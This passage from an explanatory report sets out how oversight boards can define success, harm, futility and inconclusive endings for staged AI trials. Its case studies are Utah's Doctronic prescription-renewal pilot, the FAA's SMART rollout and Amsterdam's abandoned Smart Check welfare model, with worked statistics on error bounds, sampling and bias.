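When a restarted trial ends, the board has to state what the trial established. It needs criteria for four possible outcomes, because an unfavourable verdict can rest on a finding that the system is dangerous or on a finding that it isn't worth having.

### Success, harm, futility and no conclusion

A trial ends in success if the evidence meets the criteria for safety and benefit the board set beforehand. It ends in harm if the evidence shows the risk exceeds the agreed limit. It ends in futility if a worthwhile benefit is unlikely to appear however long the trial continues, even if the system is safe. If the evidence supports none of these, the trial is inconclusive.

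The London board could define the trial's possible endings using the harm budget's limit of 0.23 percent unsafe recommendations and a hypothetical requirement that the agent save at least 10 kilograms of fuel per flight.

| Ending | Unsafe recommendations out of 21,600 | 95 percent interval for fuel saved per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 37 or fewer | Entirely above 10 kg |
| Harm | 63 or more | Any |
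| Futility | 62 or fewer | Entirely below 10 kg |
| Inconclusive | Any other result | Any other result |

If the agent makes 37 or fewer unsafe recommendations, the board can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below the limit. If it makes 63 or more, the board can be equally confident that the rate is above the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.14 percent would have about a 90 percent chance of making 37 or fewer. At 0.2 percent, which the halting rule treated as acceptable, the chance is only about 19 percent. The board should do this calculation before the trial, because it may prefer a longer trial to one that probably won't show whether an acceptable agent's rate is above or below the limit.

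It can be clear well before the last day that a trial is futile. Suppose that after 90 days the agent has saved an average of 2 kilograms per flight, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8. To finish with an average of 10, it would have to save 18 kilograms per flight in the second half. Even if its true saving were 10, the chance of that would be about 0.4 percent. Continuing for the remaining 90 days would expose passengers to the agent's mistakes with almost no prospect of a result that justified using it.

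An inconclusive trial puts the most pressure on the board, because more data might settle the matter. Extending the trial is reasonable if the board has fixed the amount of extra data in advance and allowed for the extra look at the results. Otherwise a mediocre agent gets repeated chances to pass by luck. The agent should also be out of live use while the board decides, or an undecided trial could become permanent deployment.

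### A trial can finish without a halt and still fail

Wald's test, the sequential halting rule worked out earlier, would halt the London trial on its last day only if the count of unsafe recommendations had reached 82. An agent that made 70 at a steady pace would never trigger it, even though 70 is a rate of 0.32 percent, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent exceeds the limit. The rule therefore can't also serve as a test for success, though this doesn't make it faulty as a halting rule.

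Success in one stage also doesn't show that a larger stage would be safe enough. The harm budget allowed a 1 percent risk of a serious loss of separation in one sector over 180 days. If the same agent ran in all 32 London sectors at the same rate, the chance of at least one such loss in that period would be about 27 percent. To keep the risk across all 32 sectors at 1 percent, the rate of unsafe recommendations would have to fall to about 0.007 percent. Demonstrating that rate would take about 41,500 recommendations with none unsafe, or almost a year's work in one sector. The regulator might accept a larger risk for a larger benefit, but it should decide that openly before the agent moves to the next sector.

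### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. It operates in the state's regulatory sandbox, which waives certain rules during a test. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

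The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) widens the pilot in three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
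| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The signed agreement requires physician review for the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't divide them by drug. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same interpretation. However, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) likewise refers to 250 requests in each group of medicines. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a rule for each class could be added later.

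It would have been better to count patients by drug class. The list contains about 190 medicines, so 250 patients average little more than one per medicine. Most of the patients could be taking common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, and the system might move to the next phase before physicians had seen it handle a request for a blood thinner.

### A patient count without a pass mark

The agreement names three benchmarks for Phase One: the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. It sets no threshold for any of them, so if physicians agreed with 80 percent of the renewals, nobody could tell from the agreement whether the system had passed.

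The state does require more than a count. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials told the state's medical licensing board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase One before Phase Two begins. They also said the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. But "consistent safety" is at best a vague metric, and officials will decide how safe is safe enough after seeing the results.

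The number of cases without a serious error is weak evidence of safety on its own. If physicians found no serious error in 250 independent cases, the rule of three would bound the rate of serious errors at about 1.2 percent. After another 1,000 clean cases, the bound would be about 0.24 percent. A service with that record could still make up to 240 serious errors in its next 100,000 prescription renewals. Renewals are also not fully independent, because one patient may renew several medicines, and a misunderstanding of that patient's history could affect all of them.

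In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the date of each change of phase and the benchmark performance that triggered it. It also expects them to compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with one another. Publishing the triggering figure afterwards lets outsiders check the decision, but it doesn't stop officials from choosing a threshold that the system has already met.

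### Five months of results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

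Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the first physician would approve 910 and the second about 60 of the other 90. As described, the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 910 and questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have approved about 828.

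On second review, physicians overturned about two-thirds of the first physicians' requests for more information, so some of the 9 percent probably reflects one doctor's caution rather than a mistake by the AI. Without a proper baseline for how often physicians disagree, 91 percent could be as good as a second doctor would achieve or noticeably worse.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun a separate review. Nonalgorithmic, using data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports that ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it. The same data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If even one of the 13 was a serious error, the rule of three no longer applies to the AI's own error rate, because it requires a record with no such errors. The flags don't show that 13 patients were harmed,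 since physicians in Phase One see each prescription before the pharmacy does.

From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. The 72 percent in the five-month results presumably excludes requests that never reached a decision, perhaps because the patient gave up or the medicine wasn't on the list. Anyone judging how much work the pilot saves physicians needs both the figure for all requests and the figure for decided cases.

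### How far the pilot has got

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began, and no announcement of Phase Two appears to have been published as of early December 2026. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

Staying in Phase One is defensible, because the state has learned things that should change the pilot. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that nobody could yet say with confidence how safe and effective such renewals were, partly because the people who choose to use the service may be unusual. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that patients on three drugs that reduce clotting answer questions about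 bleeding before each renewal, and that any worrying answer send the case to a physician. These proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards rather than a missed benchmark.

The state has also scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* therefore had no robust evidence of benefits to report, though it also reported no serious safety incidents. Putting safety first is sensible, but under this schedule the pilot can't be stopped for lack of benefit until physicians have already stopped checking each prescription in advance. Some benefits could be measured from Phase One, such as how many patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine.

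The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so the initial period ended in late October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as still running in December, so the state has presumably extended it. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review. The state can reasonably run several small trials at once, but it approved the new ones before the first had shown what happens when physicians stop checking in advance.

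### Each phase removes a different safeguard

In April, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason, but it will not apply once Phase Two begins, so the state will need a new answer to the same request.

Phase One can show how often the AI recommends a renewal that a physician would not approve, but not how quickly a physician would catch a bad renewal after the pharmacy had received it, because that never happens in Phase One. This delay is therefore the important measurement in Phase Two, since a review two days later doesn't help a patient who took the medicine the same afternoon. The state's letter requires review "soon after" the prescription is issued. An entry criterion for Phase Two could define this as a number of hours that Doctronic must meet in a rehearsal.

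Phase Three depends on sampling. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 percent are unsafe. A physician who reviews a random 5 percent has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the ten unsafe ones. With a 10 percent sample, the chance is still about 35 percent. Before entering Phase Three, the state should decide how large a rise in errors it wants to detect and within how many months, then calculate the sample size from those two numbers. It should also sample blood thinners more heavily than vitamin supplements, both of which are on the list.

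The agreement and the company's account differ on when sampling starts. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in Phase Two, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases in that phase. Physicians would then review renewals for about 100 patients instead of 1,000. If they found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

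The system may also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. Those extra approvals would be cases that were difficult for the AI. Physicians' 91 percent agreement was measured on the easy ones, so the tuned version needs its own review before anyone uses that figure to justify a phase change.

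On 24 November Utah published a draft law under which checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they have reached the patient, doesn't count as "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic, systems without such review could operate only under a sandbox agreement. Phases Two and Three of Utah's own pilot both appear to lack meaningful review. If the draft becomes law unchanged, even a fully successful pilot could not move into ordinary use, and the state would have to change the law again or keep renewing a temporary agreement.

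### SMART goes national on day 50

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) widened a trial much faster. Its SMART tool (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) went live on 21 September 2026 over the three main airports around Washington, DC. SMART plans traffic flows, for example by proposing to reroute a flight around congestion. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, so a poor recommendation would be more likely to overload a sector than to put two aircraft directly on converging paths.

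A letter of 9 October from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), describes the launch of SMART as the first part of a phased rollout, with a 90-day evaluation before wider deployment. The lawmakers asked which data the FAA would track, which metrics would define success, who would conduct the evaluation, and which benchmarks would determine whether deployment continued. They also asked whether staff could override SMART's recommendations and whether anyone recorded the overrides. They wanted the FAA to pause the tool in the meantime and to reply by 19 October.

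On 10 November, day 50, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres. The 90 days would have ended on 20 December.

In the published results, 180 reroutes saved 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. If the reroutes cover the whole 50 days, SMART produced fewer than four a day. The savings depend on an estimate of what each flight would have done otherwise, so if a forecast overestimated the delay on the original route, the saving would be overestimated too.

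These figures measure efficiency, which can improve while safety gets worse. Safety measures for a tool that reroutes traffic would include how often a reroute pushed a sector above its planned capacity and how controllers in the receiving sector rated their workload. Even if nobody had found a problem with any of the 180 reroutes, the true rate of problems could be as high as 1.7 percent.

There are fair reasons to expand a trial early. Flights cross many centres, so a tool for managing national traffic may show little of its value in one region, and waiting delays the savings if they are real. Controllers can also intervene before a poor plan leads to an accident. Medical trials sometimes stop early for success on similar grounds, but they do so under a rule written beforehand. With the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function described earlier, a first look at day 50 of 90 would require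 a p-value below about 0.009 instead of 0.05. The lawmakers' letter suggests that, a month before the expansion, they did not know of any success criterion.

### Widening in steps

Extending SMART to every centre at once also made it harder to evaluate. The FAA could have added the remaining 21 centres in random order over three months, seven a month, and compared centres using SMART with those still waiting, under the same season's weather and demand. Now that all 22 centres use it, the FAA has to compare this winter with earlier ones, and any difference in storms or schedules will be mixed up with the effect of SMART.

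Wider use can create problems that a regional trial can't reveal. One centre might safely move 20 flights an hour onto a quiet route, but if three neighbouring centres did the same, the route would become busy. A criterion for the second step should therefore cover the combined load on shared routes, which the Washington trial could hardly measure.

In London, the board could widen the trial by adding sectors, allowing busier traffic or reducing supervision. If it made all of these changes at once and unsafe recommendations doubled, it wouldn't know which change to reverse. It might first add two sectors under the old traffic limits, with the same safety officer and a full review of every recommendation. The criteria for that step would cover what is new, such as whether the agent handles the new sectors' crossing points and whether controllers who weren't in the first trial catch planted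 errors as reliably as those who were. The board would allow busier traffic later, with a separate workload limit.

The board also needs to be able to reverse each expansion, which will be harder if staffing in the new sectors has come to depend on the agent. The board could require every sector to work regular sessions without the agent and treat poor results in those sessions as a reason not to expand the trial.

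### Amsterdam stops Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam ended its trial of Smart Check because of the live results. Smart Check was a model that scored welfare applications and picked out those that staff should investigate for possible fraud or mistakes. The city wanted to put fewer people through unnecessary investigations and to select cases more fairly than caseworkers did. The best-known account of the trial is a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

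The developers left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs. In tests on past cases, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, because other inputs can carry similar information. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, which greatly reduced the difference.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. Bias reappeared in a different direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project late that year.

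The pilot showed both harm and futility, two of the four endings, and either would have been enough to stop it. The model was biased and selected no better than staff, so there was no benefit to weigh against its bias. A fairer model might still have been worth having even if it selected no better than staff, and a biased model that selected much better would have made the decision difficult.

The first correction had worked in testing, but the live trial cast doubt on that result. A second correction would have needed another trial on people applying for welfare, with no particular reason to expect a better outcome. Stopping didn't make the selection of applications fair. Caseworkers still made the selection, and their choices can be biased too, so the city still had reason to measure those choices by the same standard.

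A criterion about bias has to limit the difference between groups in both directions and name every group that the board intends to compare. If Amsterdam had required only that the model not wrongly flag foreign nationals more often than Dutch nationals, the live results would have passed, because the bias had reversed.

A comparison of error rates between groups needs enough cases. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30 of 100 honest applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 23, so chance could explain it. With 400 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 17. If a board accepts "no significant difference" as a pass, a trial with fewer people is easier to pass. The board should instead set a margin, as the MASAI breast-screening trial did, and require the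 whole interval to lie within it.

### What decided each outcome

| | Doctronic | SMART | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled beforehand | Number of patients in each phase; names of benchmarks | A 90-day evaluation, according to lawmakers | Aims of fairer selection and fewer needless investigations |
| Left open | The level that each benchmark must reach | What would count as success, as far as lawmakers knew | How the city would weigh bias against usefulness |
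| Outcome so far | Physicians still reviewed every renewal after seven months | National expansion on day 50 | Abandoned after the live pilot |
| Apparent basis | Officials' judgement that safety needed more evidence | The FAA's decision, with efficiency results published | Bias and no improvement over caseworkers |

Utah and the FAA set minimums of 250 patients and 90 days, which a trial can reach whether or not the system works, so reaching them can't distinguish a good system from a bad one. Such minimums are still useful because they prevent a verdict based on the first encouraging week. But the FAA's early expansion shows that they only give this protection if somebody is obliged to respect them.

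Amsterdam's aims were clear enough for Smart Check to fail them. They did not specify how much bias was too much, but the model was biased and no more useful than the existing staff, so it failed under any interpretation of the aims. A closer result would have been harder to judge without numeric limits. If Smart Check had found slightly more errors than caseworkers but wrongly flagged slightly more women, the city would have had to decide after seeing the result whether to accept that trade-off.

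Utah could still avoid that position by publishing two limits before Phase Two. The first would be a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI, measured against how often physicians agree with each other. The second would be a maximum number of unsafe renewals in each drug class. Since officials have already seen the first results, they should apply these limits only to renewals made after they publish them.
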